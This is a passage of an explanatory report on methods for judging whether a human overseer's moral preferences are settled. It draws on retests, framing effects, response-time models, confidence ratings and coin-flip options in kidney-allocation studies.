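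Suppose one overseer answers the same 200 questions in three sessions, with A and B equally common overall. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the answers in sessions 1 and 2, and so on. (For evenly balanced answers, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 80% agreement is a correlation of 0.6.) Heise's model assumes that the answers are equally reliable in every session, that errors in different sessions are unrelated, and that the view in session 3 depends on the view in session 2 but not directly on the one before. Each correlation is then the reliability multiplied by how well the underlying views persisted over the gap, and the persistence from session 1 to session 3 is the product of the two shorter steps. Dividing cancels the persistence:

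reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

persistence from session 1 to session 2 = r₁₃ / r₂₃

An overseer who keeps every view but gives the wrong answer 11% of the time agrees with themselves on 80% of the questions in any two sessions. The correlation between each pair of the three sessions is 0.6, so the reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.6 and the persistence is 1. A second overseer never gives the wrong answer but reverses a fifth of their views between one session and the next. Their neighbouring sessions also agree on 80% of the questions, so the two overseers would look the same if each had only two sessions. The second overseer's sessions 1 and 3 agree where the view never reversed (0.8 × 0.8) or reversed twice (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68% and a correlation of 0.36. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.36 = 1 and a persistence of 0.6.

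Unfortunately, overseers who lack settled views can produce the same numbers:

| Overseer | Neighbouring sessions agree | Sessions 1 and 3 agree | Reliability | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every view, answers wrongly 11% of the time | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Has firm views on 60% of questions, tosses a coin on the rest | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Never slips, reverses a fifth of views between sessions | 80% | 68% | 1 | 0.6 |
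| Has no views, repeats the last session's answer 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin | 80% | 68% | 1 | 0.6 |

The formula classifies a coin toss as an unreliable report of a lasting view, and an overseer who half remembers the last session as someone with perfectly clear views that keep changing. So three sessions can separate lasting change from temporary errors if memory doesn't affect the answers, but they can't show that the overseer had a view. The figures in the table are also exact expected values, but with 200 questions, chance alone could move each agreement rate by about six percentage points in either direction. Six repeated pairs would be far too few to apply the method to one person.

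The kidney studies contain evidence of this kind for groups. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session and checked how often two of a person's models would make the same decision. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Pure noise would not make agreement depend on the gap, so a little of the disagreement seems to be drift in how people decide.

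In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues measured how often session models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%, a surprisingly small difference. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few choices. To allow for this, the researchers simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error, and two models of the same simulated participant agreed 88.6% of the time. They read the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But a real person who kept one rule and made some random errors would also fall below 88.6%.

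Keswani and colleagues went on to divide their participants at the median, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their fitted models were:

| Answers | Fitted model | People | Use of patient features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few, with growing weight on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at the start, then narrowing in the same way |
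| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many in every session |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most, with weights that moved from session to session |

A split at the median always puts about half of the sample in the unstable group, however consistent people are, so the sizes of the groups don't measure how common instability is. The 55 people with unstable answers and a stable model are perhaps the best candidates for close calls, since their way of weighing patients seemed to stay the same while their answers varied. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures spent less time on each choice than those 55. They may have answered more carelessly, or approached each pair afresh, as Keswani and colleagues suggest.

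AI models predicted the choices of these 153 people less accurately. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the people who were stable on both measures. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's pooled choices, though that model did worse than the personal ones for every group. Some of the extra error probably comes from variability in these people's answers, which more data won't remove.

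But the error for this group also tended to rise with the number of questions since training, clearly for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions and less clearly for the second. Constant noise would not make the error grow, so this is another hint of drift. Growing fatigue could also explain it, since later answers might contain more mistakes.

Even where people's answers changed, it isn't clear that they had changed their minds in the ordinary sense. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared sacrificial dilemmas with two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on all of them. The changes were hard to explain as people reconsidering in light of reasons. Trained annotators may also change their labels because they have learned. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had annotators label the same texts for techniques of social influence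 before and after a long labelling task, to study how their competence developed. In a design like that, a changed label may well be an improvement, in which case an AI that averaged the two labels would keep part of the annotator's early mistake.

### When a retest misleads

When someone with a settled view answers by mistake, the view looks unsettled. In the table of three sessions, answering by mistake 11% of the time has the same effect as having no view on 40% of the questions. A confirmation window like the one in the kidney experiment guards against misplaced clicks, but not against misread numbers.

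Habit can make a participant's view look more or less settled than it is. A participant who always clicks on the left-hand patient appears perfectly consistent if the layout never changes, but appears to choose at random if the researchers randomly swap the patients' positions, as both kidney studies did. Swapping makes a repeat harder to recognise, but the instability measured in these studies then includes any effect of layout as well as changes from one day to another.

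A habit based on the patients' features is harder to detect. Someone facing 60 pairs might adopt "whoever has waited longest" as a shortcut and apply it consistently for two weeks. They would pass every retest, even with the layout shuffled, whether or not they would defend the rule if asked. Keswani and colleagues' data contain a hint of this. At the end of the study, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, and the people with the most stable answers gave scores that matched their choices least well. They reported that many features mattered, but their choices depended on a few. The result is statistically borderline, and it didn't appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words, so it may be due more to the scoring scale than to the participants.

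Because choices alone rarely reveal why a particular person changed their answer, Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. For some participants, they also suggest pointing out the inconsistencies. An AI could do the same by showing its overseer the two conflicting answers and asking what happened. An overseer who had made a mistake could correct it, and one who had changed their mind could explain why. But an overseer with no view might produce a reason as readily as they produced the answers. If they then stuck to that reason, asking would have helped create the settled view that the AI was trying to detect.

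## Changing the wording and the order of the question

Besides retesting an overseer with the same question on another day, researchers can reword the question without changing its content. In the kidney question, they could describe patient B as gaining 20 years of life with the transplant or as losing 20 years without it. Both descriptions give the same facts, so if an overseer chooses B after reading about the gain and A after reading about the loss, the answer depends partly on the wording.

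An overseer can give the same answer on every retest and still change it when the question is reworded. If the AI only ever describes the gain, for example, the overseer may answer B every time. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, points out that people's answers can be stable under each frame and still contradict each other across frames. A settled view has to hold under any fair wording. Builders have to judge fairness from the text itself, because if they ruled out every wording that changed an answer, no overseer could fail the rewording test.

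### How far wording moves moral judgments

The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was favoured by 72% of participants when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, and by 22% when it described the same outcomes as deaths.

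That swing of 50 percentage points is larger than usual. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that put moral questions in a positive and a negative version. When different groups saw the two versions, their answers differed by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). If people were otherwise evenly divided, roughly 60% of one group would choose an option and 40% of the other. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and suspiciously many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. After the researchers added 93 hypothetical missing results, the average fell to 0.22, or about 55% against 45%.

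These averages describe groups, but an AI needs to know how many individuals would change their answer. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to estimate this from published group results, most of them on the order of questions. In one experiment, participants judged a man who lies to sell a faulty car, once to a stranger and once to a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66% when the friend came first. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of people would have given the same judgment in either order. Across all the statistically significant effects in the review, that share averages 80%.

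McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't measure the chance that a randomly chosen person's answer depends on the frame. The 22 points are a net change, so if the frame moved some people the other way, it affected more than 22% of them. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that the average doesn't show whether a fifth of people always follow the frame or everyone follows it a fifth of the time. Outside the laboratory, several irrelevant influences may act on one judgment. If there were three, each with an independent 20% chance of deciding the answer, at least one would do so about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on whether such influences combine this way.

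Some questions are much more sensitive to order than others. In a 2008 study by Lanteri and colleagues, which the review includes, participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway trolley: diverting it onto a track where it kills one person, and pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Diverting the trolley was acceptable to 94% of participants when that question came first and to 78% when it came after the footbridge question. Pushing the man was acceptable to 46% in one order and 48% in the other, so the order barely mattered even though people were almost evenly divided.

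Expertise doesn't seem to reduce the effect of wording much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In versions of the disease problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky programme when the question counted deaths and 32% when it counted people saved. The others chose it 83% and 43% of the time. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long as the rest, but the wording influenced them just as much.

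About a quarter of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on such framing problems before the study, and 40% said so about trolley problems. The effects were no smaller among these people, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Asking overseers whether they have a settled view is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

None of these participants was overseeing an AI. A 2014 study by Reyna and colleagues, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, came closer to professional judgment and found that intelligence analysts were more likely than students to show a framing effect in the disease problem. But Demaree-Cotton cites a review of research outside morality in which framing effects shrank or vanished when people held strong attitudes or were personally involved. An overseer who decides routine cases in their own field may therefore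 be steadier than the participants in these studies.

### Conflicting choices and incomplete rankings

Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer people's preferences from choices that depend on presentation. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", such as the order of the options or the time of the decision. Roughly, they rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This rule ranks neither patient above the other for an overseer who chooses B under the gain wording and A under the loss wording. Bernheim and Rangel leave such pairs unranked and don't try to decide which choice reflects what the person really wants, because their method relies on choices alone.

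An AI could adopt a cautious version of this rule, acting alone where the overseer's choices never conflict and asking where they do. This standard is demanding because a single slip creates a gap, and nearly all the participants in the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues would have at least one gap. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard choices that someone made while confused or manipulated, but the analyst needs separate grounds for saying that the person was confused or manipulated.

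They also suggest a test for telling a frame from a difference in content, and it suits decisions that an overseer hands to an AI. A feature belongs to the content if it stays the same when somebody else makes the choice. For example, Patient A will have waited five years whoever decides, so the wait is content. The order in which the overseer reads the facts concerns only the person reading, so it is part of the frame.

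### Consistent people and people who follow the frame

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) divides people into those who choose the same option under either frame and those whose choice depends on the frame. Suppose researchers randomly assign each participant only one of two wordings, and 70% choose patient A under wording 1 and 40% under wording 2. Goldin and Reck show that researchers can still work out how many people would choose the same patient under both wordings if they assume "frame monotonicity", meaning that the change of wording moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

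In this example, wording 1 can only push people towards A. Anyone who chooses A under wording 2 would also choose A under wording 1, so 40% of people always choose A. The 30% who choose B under wording 1 would also choose B under wording 2. The remaining 30% choose A under wording 1 and B under wording 2. Among the people whose answer stays the same, 40 out of 70, or 57%, favour A.

Without monotonicity, many other mixtures of people fit the same two percentages:

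| Assumption | Always A | Always B | A only under wording 1 | A only under wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected moves the same way | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| As many people as possible move the opposite way | 10% | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Everyone answers at random, with a 70% chance of A under wording 1 and 40% under wording 2 | 28% | 18% | 42% | 12% |

In every row, the share who always choose A plus the share who choose it only under one wording is 70% for wording 1 and 40% for wording 2. With these totals, anywhere from 30% to 90% of people could change their answer with the wording. In the last row, nobody has a fixed answer, and the people who seem consistent give the same answer under both wordings only by chance.

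A change in wording sometimes moves people in opposite directions. The review by Demaree-Cotton includes a 2013 study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich on whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one person to save others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the story was about "you" and 53% when it was about "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. In a sample with equal numbers of both groups, the totals would be about 28% for "you" and 31% for "Jim". Researchers who saw only those totals might conclude that the wording hardly mattered, even though at least 30% of the sample would have answered differently under the other version.

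Monotonicity is easier to defend for default options, since people who make no choice all get the default. In kidney allocation, it would fail if some overseers gave more weight to the first fact on the sheet and others to the last.

Goldin and Reck assume that even people who follow the frame have a preference, and try to estimate it from people who choose consistently. This is risky because the two groups' preferences can differ. In their data on workplace pensions, the employees whose enrolment depended most on the default were more likely to prefer enrolling than the consistent employees were. An overseer who has not settled a question has no preference to estimate, but the method would still assign one.

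### Testing one overseer under both wordings

To learn whether a particular overseer is consistent, the AI generally has to see their answers under both wordings. Under monotonicity, one answer is sometimes enough. In the example, an overseer who chooses B under wording 1 has done so despite the push towards A, and would also choose B under wording 2. An overseer who chooses A under wording 1 has a 43% chance (30 out of 70) of being someone who follows the wording. An AI that expects the answer A therefore learns more by using the wording that favours B. This only works if the AI knows which answer each wording favours and the overseer doesn't answer by mistake.

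Most published studies compare separate groups of people. McDonald and colleagues found that only 19 of 109 articles showed the same people both frames. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that comparing separate groups can't accurately estimate the size of moral framing effects. They tested four kinds of effect by showing the same people both frames.

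The experiments in *Moral preference reversals* changed the task as well as the wording. Participants judged two acts, killing one person directly to save many others and killing one person indirectly to save a few. They judged the direct killing worse when they saw each act separately, but the indirect killing worse when they saw the two together. The reversal also appeared when the same people did both tasks. An annotator might likewise score one chatbot reply higher than another, then choose the lower-scored reply when comparing the two directly.

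Asking the question both ways can affect the second answer. In the study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, participants saw a second problem of the same kind with the opposite frame. Their answers were closer to an even split than those of people who saw that problem first, so the earlier problem evidently influenced the later answer. An overseer who remembers the first answer may also repeat it, as in a retest.

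People also sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, so one flip between wordings is weak evidence that the wording caused it. The AI could instead alternate the two wordings over four well-separated occasions. An overseer whose answer depends on the wording would answer A, B, A, B. An overseer who answered by tossing a coin would produce that sequence one time in 16.

### What a flip can mean

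Even a reliable flip doesn't prove that the question is unsettled, because the two wordings may differ in content without anyone having noticed. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". It would then make sense to prefer the certain programme when outcomes are described as people saved, and the risky one when they are described as deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the pattern would then be the same whether a problem came first or second. Demaree-Cotton makes an objection similar to Mandel's about swapping "Jim" for "you", since people know a great deal about their own abilities and motives and nothing about Jim's.

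Near-synonyms can change the question too. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, found that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". An overseer can consistently think that an act is wrong but that nobody is to blame. An AI that reworded its questions by swapping in near-synonyms would mistake distinctions like this for indecision.

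A misreading can also cause a flip, for instance if one version uses a double negative. An indifferent overseer may choose whichever patient comes first on the sheet and flip whenever the order changes, though their settled view is that either would do. A slight preference is also easier to flip than a strong one. Suppose that, in the scoring formula from the kidney studies, one wording adds 0.6 to d, the difference between the patients' scores, and another subtracts 0.6. An overseer with a slight lean towards A (d = 0.4) would choose A 73% of the time under the first wording and 45% under the second, so their usual answer would change to B. An overseer with a strong lean (d = 2) would choose A 93% and 80% of the time, so their usual answer would still be A.

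The second overseer favours A less strongly under one wording, and a choice between two boxes can hide this. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing effects on the strength of people's moral intuitions matter even if the content of those intuitions stays the same. A rating of how strongly the overseer favours A could show such a shift before it was large enough to reverse the choice.

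If the answer doesn't flip, that shows only that it is stable across the wordings and orders the AI tried. Five facts about the patients can appear in 120 orders. Suppose the overseer chooses A whenever waiting time comes before years gained, and B otherwise. Two randomly chosen orders would produce the same answer half the time, and five would all produce the same answer one time in 16. Changing the order also wouldn't test whether the answer depends on using "gain" or "lose".

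### Trying wordings on a simulated overseer

An AI that already has a model of its overseer could use it to predict the overseer's answers to hundreds of wordings of a question, without taking any of the overseer's time. The AI might act alone if the predicted answer stayed the same, and ask the overseer if it kept changing.

The model's answer may flip when the overseer's would not. A model that learned from one fixed sheet has no evidence about how the overseer responds to another layout, so its answers to the new layout are guesses. It might change its answer because of a phrase that the overseer would never notice. It might also ignore the order of the facts, because the order never varied in training, and then an overseer whose answer always changes with the order would look settled.

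Testing the model against the overseer on a sample of questions would show how far to trust it. Suppose that changing the wording would change the overseer's answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and that the model's answer changes on 160 of those and on 160 of the other 800. The overseer's answer would then change on only half of the 320 questions where the model's does, and on 40, or about 6%, of the 680 where the model's doesn't. A model this accurate couldn't establish that any particular question was unsettled, but it could help the AI choose which questions to put to the overseer in two wordings. To estimate these error rates, the AI would first need the overseer's answers to some questions in both wordings, including some where the model's answer doesn't change.

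## Hesitation, response time and stated confidence

Retests and rewordings both take extra questions, but a computer can record response time without asking anything more, and the overseer can report their confidence with one more click. Hesitation is mostly a sign of how strong the overseer's preference is. It is a much weaker sign of whether they have one, even though one would expect an undecided overseer to hesitate and a firm one to answer quickly and feel sure.

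### From preference to response time

Psychologists often explain response times with the drift-diffusion model. In its account of the kidney question, the overseer reads the sheet and starts to weigh the two patients, keeping a mental tally that begins at 0. Considerations in favour of A raise the tally, and those in favour of B lower it. The tally moves at an average rate v, called the drift, with random noise added. The overseer answers A when the tally reaches an upper boundary at b, or B when it reaches a lower boundary at −b. A large drift in either direction represents a strong preference, while a high boundary represents caution, because the overseer then needs more evidence before answering.

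If the noise is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, two formulas follow:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vb))

average time = (b/v) × tanh(vb), or b² when v = 0

With b = 1, an overseer with no drift (v = 0) chooses A 50% of the time and takes 1 unit of time on average. At v = 1, they choose A 88% of the time and take 0.76 units on average. At v = 2, they choose A 98% of the time and take 0.48 units. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula from the kidney studies, with d = 2vb, so the model adds only the prediction about time.

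That addition can make a single answer informative. Suppose an AI knows that b = 1 and thinks its overseer is equally likely to have a strong preference (v = 2 or v = −2, with no hint which) or no lean (v = 0). The overseer answers A after 2 units of time. The choice of A doesn't help the AI tell the two cases apart, because it had a 50% chance in both. But an overseer with no lean takes at least that long about 11% of the time, and one with a strong preference only 0.3% of the time. Under the model, an answer that takes time t multiplies the odds of "no lean" by e^(2t)/3.76, which is about 2 for t = 1 and 14.5 for t = 2. Even an instant answer would favour a strong preference by less than 4 to 1, so a slow answer can be much stronger evidence than a fast one.

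Response times also help when every answer comes from a different person. If two camps of equal size strongly favour opposite patients, half of the answers are A, as they would be if nobody leaned either way. But the average time is 0.48 in the divided group and 1 in the undecided one. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that one choice and one response time from each of many anonymous people are enough to recover the group's average drift, which can't be recovered from choices alone. Their method assumes that everyone has the same boundary and estimates it mainly from the fastest answers. In tests on simulated data and on real people's choices between rewards available at different times, it did as well as a version that was given the true boundary, while a method that used only choices stayed biased.

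### What response times add to machine learning

If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the average choice is tanh(vb), and dividing it by the average time gives a simple result:

average choice / average time = v / b

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to learn people's preferences from fewer questions. The ratio helps mainly when preferences are strong. An overseer with v = 2 chooses A 98% of the time and one with v = 4 almost always does, so it takes many choices to tell them apart. Their average response times, 0.48 and 0.25, differ by a factor of about two. In the paper's example, an online shop's customers skip nearly every product. Their choices are almost all the same, but they skip faster when they are less interested.

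Li and colleagues found that response times add little when preferences are weak. Under the formulas, the close call with d = 0.4 has a drift of 0.2 and an average time of 0.99, almost the same as the average of 1 for no lean. Response times are therefore least useful when the AI needs to distinguish a slight lean from none.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated response times. Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to real choices and response times from three datasets, but then tested their method on simulated versions of those participants. Given a fixed total time for questions, it picked the wrong option less often than methods that used only choices. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the approach to neural networks in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, using a training method that tolerates errors in the estimated average response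 time. They proved that, for simple reward models, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the method uses only choices, but much more slowly when it also uses response times. Their most realistic test used a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times. Simulated people follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these tests show how much response times would help if the model were right.

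*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that a faster answer indicates a stronger preference than a slower one within a group of similar cases, such as one annotator's answers or texts of similar length. It ranks the answers in each group by speed and trains the AI to assign larger differences in value between the options when the answer was faster. Grouping by annotator keeps a slow reader from looking indecisive next to a quick one. With simulated response times, the method matched standard training on choices while using 61% to 83% of the data.

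Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, and found that measured response times were not a useful sign of preference strength. They suggest this was because each task also required annotators to grade the strength of their preference, judge several qualities of the replies and justify their choice. When the researchers ranked comparisons by how much four annotators agreed, the trained model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. The annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

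A smaller study did find a benefit from measured response times. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods and received one food at random from the pair they chose. A version of GPT-2 was given a few choices from people who were not in its training data and predicted their next ones. With 16 examples, adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%. The same model gained far more on simulated people unlike those in its training data (from 69.4% to 87.5%), but lost two percentage points on simulated people like those in its training data. Sun and colleagues warn that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

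Choosing a snack takes little reading, and the model in this study also had each participant's own ratings of the foods. The crowdworkers who judged chatbot replies did work closer to overseeing an AI, and their response times did not help. An overseer reviewing a page of code or a patient's file is probably more like the crowdworkers than the people choosing snacks.

### Asking people how sure they are

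An AI could also ask for the overseer's confidence directly. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people for theirs in experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one task, participants stated how much a lottery was worth to them, then gave the percentage chance that their true valuation lay within a $1 window around that amount. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt "cognitive uncertainty". VoxEU's *Cognitive uncertainty* describes an interval version of the measure, in which a person might say that a 70% chance of winning $20 is worth between $11 and $15.

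Participants expressed some doubt in more than 80% of the lottery decisions, even though the question was about their own preferences. Their level of doubt was fairly consistent from one decision to the next (a correlation of about 0.7). Doubt also correlated strongly with how much their answers varied when the same problem was repeated, so an overseer's stated confidence may give an AI some of the information it would get from repeating a question.

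Answers people give when unsure can mislead an AI that learns from them. When Enke and Graeber's participants were unsure, their valuations responded less to changes in the odds of winning. In *Behavioral attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 93% of their experiments on many kinds of economic decision. An earlier version of the paper reports 30 experiments. If an unsure overseer reacted the same way, extra years of life would affect their choice between two patients too little. The AI might conclude that the overseer cares little about years of life, when the overseer didn't know how to weigh them.

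Low confidence doesn't show that a preference is missing, though. Enke and Graeber say their measure also reflects poor memory and trouble with calculation. When they displayed the probabilities as algebraic expressions, participants became less sure, although the lotteries were the same. Similarly, an overseer might firmly believe that the kidney should go to the patient who would gain the most healthy years, and still be unsure which patient that is.

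High confidence can also make an answer more stable without making it better. Enke and Graeber cite a 2013 study by De Martino and colleagues among the evidence that people are often aware of how noisy their choices are. But other things affect confidence too. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* reports a perceptual experiment in which the researchers slightly raised participants' confidence without changing their accuracy or speed. Participants whose confidence rose more also had a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69). That result comes from only 28 people, but it suggests that an overseer who became confident for no good reason might give the same answer on a retest because of that confidence.

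Unsure people may also be easier to steer. In Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (2021), people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. An AI that showed its own prediction next to the question might therefore get agreement from overseers who had no view. It would do better to collect the answer and the confidence rating before showing any prediction.

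### Slow answers from firm overseers

The drift-diffusion model has two main settings, v and b, and different combinations can produce the same response time:

| Overseer | v | b | Chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for A | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Close call | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| No lean | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Strong preference for A, very careful | 2 | 2 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 |
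| No lean, careless | 0 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.09 |
| Strongly drawn to A on some days and B on others | 2 or −2 | 1 | 50% | 0.48 |

The very careful overseer might be a doctor who applies a firm principle but checks every figure before answering. On average, this doctor takes almost exactly as long as someone with no lean. The careless overseer favours neither patient but answers about five times faster than the first overseer in the table. An AI that assumed b = 1 and saw only one answer from each person would wrongly infer a very strong preference from this speed.

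Easy questions can expose both errors. Suppose one patient is so clearly better that v = 4 for everybody. The careful overseer would take 0.50 units on average, twice as long as someone with b = 1, which shows that they are slow even when the answer is obvious. The careless overseer would still be very fast but would pick the wrong patient about 8% of the time.

Response time also includes reading time, which is not part of the weighing. If one unit of time in the model is ten seconds, an overseer with a strong preference decides in about five seconds and one with no lean in ten. If the overseer with the strong preference had a sheet that took five seconds longer to read, they would look as undecided as the one with no lean. Li and colleagues found that ignoring reading time did little harm in their simulations, but they assumed that it was constant for each person. Sawarni and colleagues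 point out that reading time may depend on the text when the task involves language.

The AI could measure reading time by giving the same overseer factual questions of equal length. These have to require reading the whole sheet, and "who has waited longer?" needs only one line. Asking which patient would work more hours in total over the years gained comes closer, because the overseer has to find and combine several figures. If that takes nine seconds and choosing between the patients takes 19, about ten seconds remain for weighing the choice. This estimate is rough, because an overseer may read more carefully when a patient's life depends on the answer, but it would keep the AI from treating every long or technical question as unsettled.

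The last overseer in the table forms a new preference on each occasion, always a strong one, but its direction can change. This overseer answers as quickly as a firm one and probably feels as certain, so the AI couldn't tell them apart by speed or confidence if it asked only once. If it asked on several occasions, fast answers that kept changing would be evidence against a close call, which should produce slow answers. The AI would also have to rule out carelessness by asking some easy questions, and a lasting change of mind by checking the dates of the answers.

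The basic model predicts that one person's A answers and B answers to the same question take equally long on average, so it can't by itself explain why unusual answers were slower in the kidney experiment.

### A close call or no view

Even a perfect estimate of the drift v would not distinguish a close call from a missing view if the overseer without a view leans neither way. In both cases v is near 0, as is d in the scoring formula from the kidney studies.

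Adding a confidence rating doesn't necessarily help. *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* proposes a model in which people put more effort into a decision when the options are close in value or when they are unsure how much they value them. Under moderate conditions, the extra effort doesn't fully make up for the difficulty, so confidence falls in both cases. The AI should therefore expect a slow, unsure answer both from an overseer who values the options almost equally and from one who is unsure what they are worth.

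A more promising method is to ask about each option separately, and more than once. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, participants rated every item twice and chose between pairs of items. They were more likely to choose the item with the higher average rating when the two averages were further apart (a regression coefficient of 0.28), and less likely when their ratings of the same item varied more (−0.15). Each effect remained after controlling for the other.

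Asking people how certain they are about their ratings seems to work less well. In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, a study of choices among three options, the gap in value between the best option and the next best strongly predicted how fast people chose. Their stated certainty about the values was only weakly related to speed (p = 0.065) and had no detectable relation to whether they chose consistently with their ratings.

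For the kidney question, the AI could ask the overseer to score each patient out of 100 on two separate days. Scores of 70 and 71 for A, and 68 and 69 for B, would suggest a close call or near-indifference. Scores of 70 and 35 for A, and 40 and 75 for B, would suggest that the overseer had formed a new opinion each time. The AI could also slightly improve one patient's prospects in the question, which should break a true tie but may not sway an overseer who doesn't know how to compare the patients. Repeated scores have the same weakness as other retests, because an overseer who remembers giving A a 70 may give it again.

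## Letting people decline to choose

An overseer who has to pick one of two patients will name one whether or not they have a view. Letting the overseer decline reveals indecision that a forced choice hides. But people also decline because they dislike the responsibility or think chance should decide, so a refusal needs as much interpretation as a changed answer.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups of online participants the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependents and how much alcohol they drank. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin". On every question, the patient who got more votes was the same in both groups.

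| Group and treatment of coin flips | Majority patient | Minority patient | Majority patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, 275 flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Could flip a coin, 275 flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Dropping the coin flips assumes the undecided people would have divided like everyone else if forced to choose, while splitting the flips assumes they would have divided evenly. The forced result lies between the results these assumptions give. To match it, about 195 of the 275 undecided votes, or 71%, would have to go to the majority patient. People who wanted to flip a coin therefore seem to have leaned the same way as the others, but less strongly. McElfresh and colleagues reject both assumptions (p < 0.01), but their test treats all the votes as independent even though each participant cast 15, so the p-value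 overstates the evidence.

On one question, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 who had to pick a patient picked the same one. McElfresh and colleagues describe a case in which this could easily happen. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Nearly everyone who has to choose picks the lighter drinker, but most people flip the coin if they can. An overseer like this would give the same answer on every forced retest because the one-drink difference always breaks the tie, but they may still think it a poor reason to let somebody die.

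### Why people might choose the coin

McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations of indecision into mathematical models. Each patient has a value u, calculated as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each possible answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. In the small-difference model, the score is d = u(A) − u(B) for patient A, −d for patient B, and a fixed threshold λ for the coin:

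P(coin) = e^λ / (e^d + e^(−d) + e^λ)

With λ = 1, the overseer chooses the coin 58% of the time when the patients are level (d = 0) and 27% of the time when d = 2. The other models change the scores so that the overseer favours the coin in different situations.

To compare the models, the researchers gave 132 new participants 40 random pairs of patients each. They set aside the 26 who never chose the coin. For each of the other 106, they fitted every model separately to half of the person's answers and tested it on the rest.

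| The person tends to choose the coin when | Best fit for |
|---|---|
| The patients' values are close | 29 people |
| Both patients are attractive candidates | 22 people |
| The patients' values are far apart | 11 people |
| Both patients are poor candidates | 8 people |
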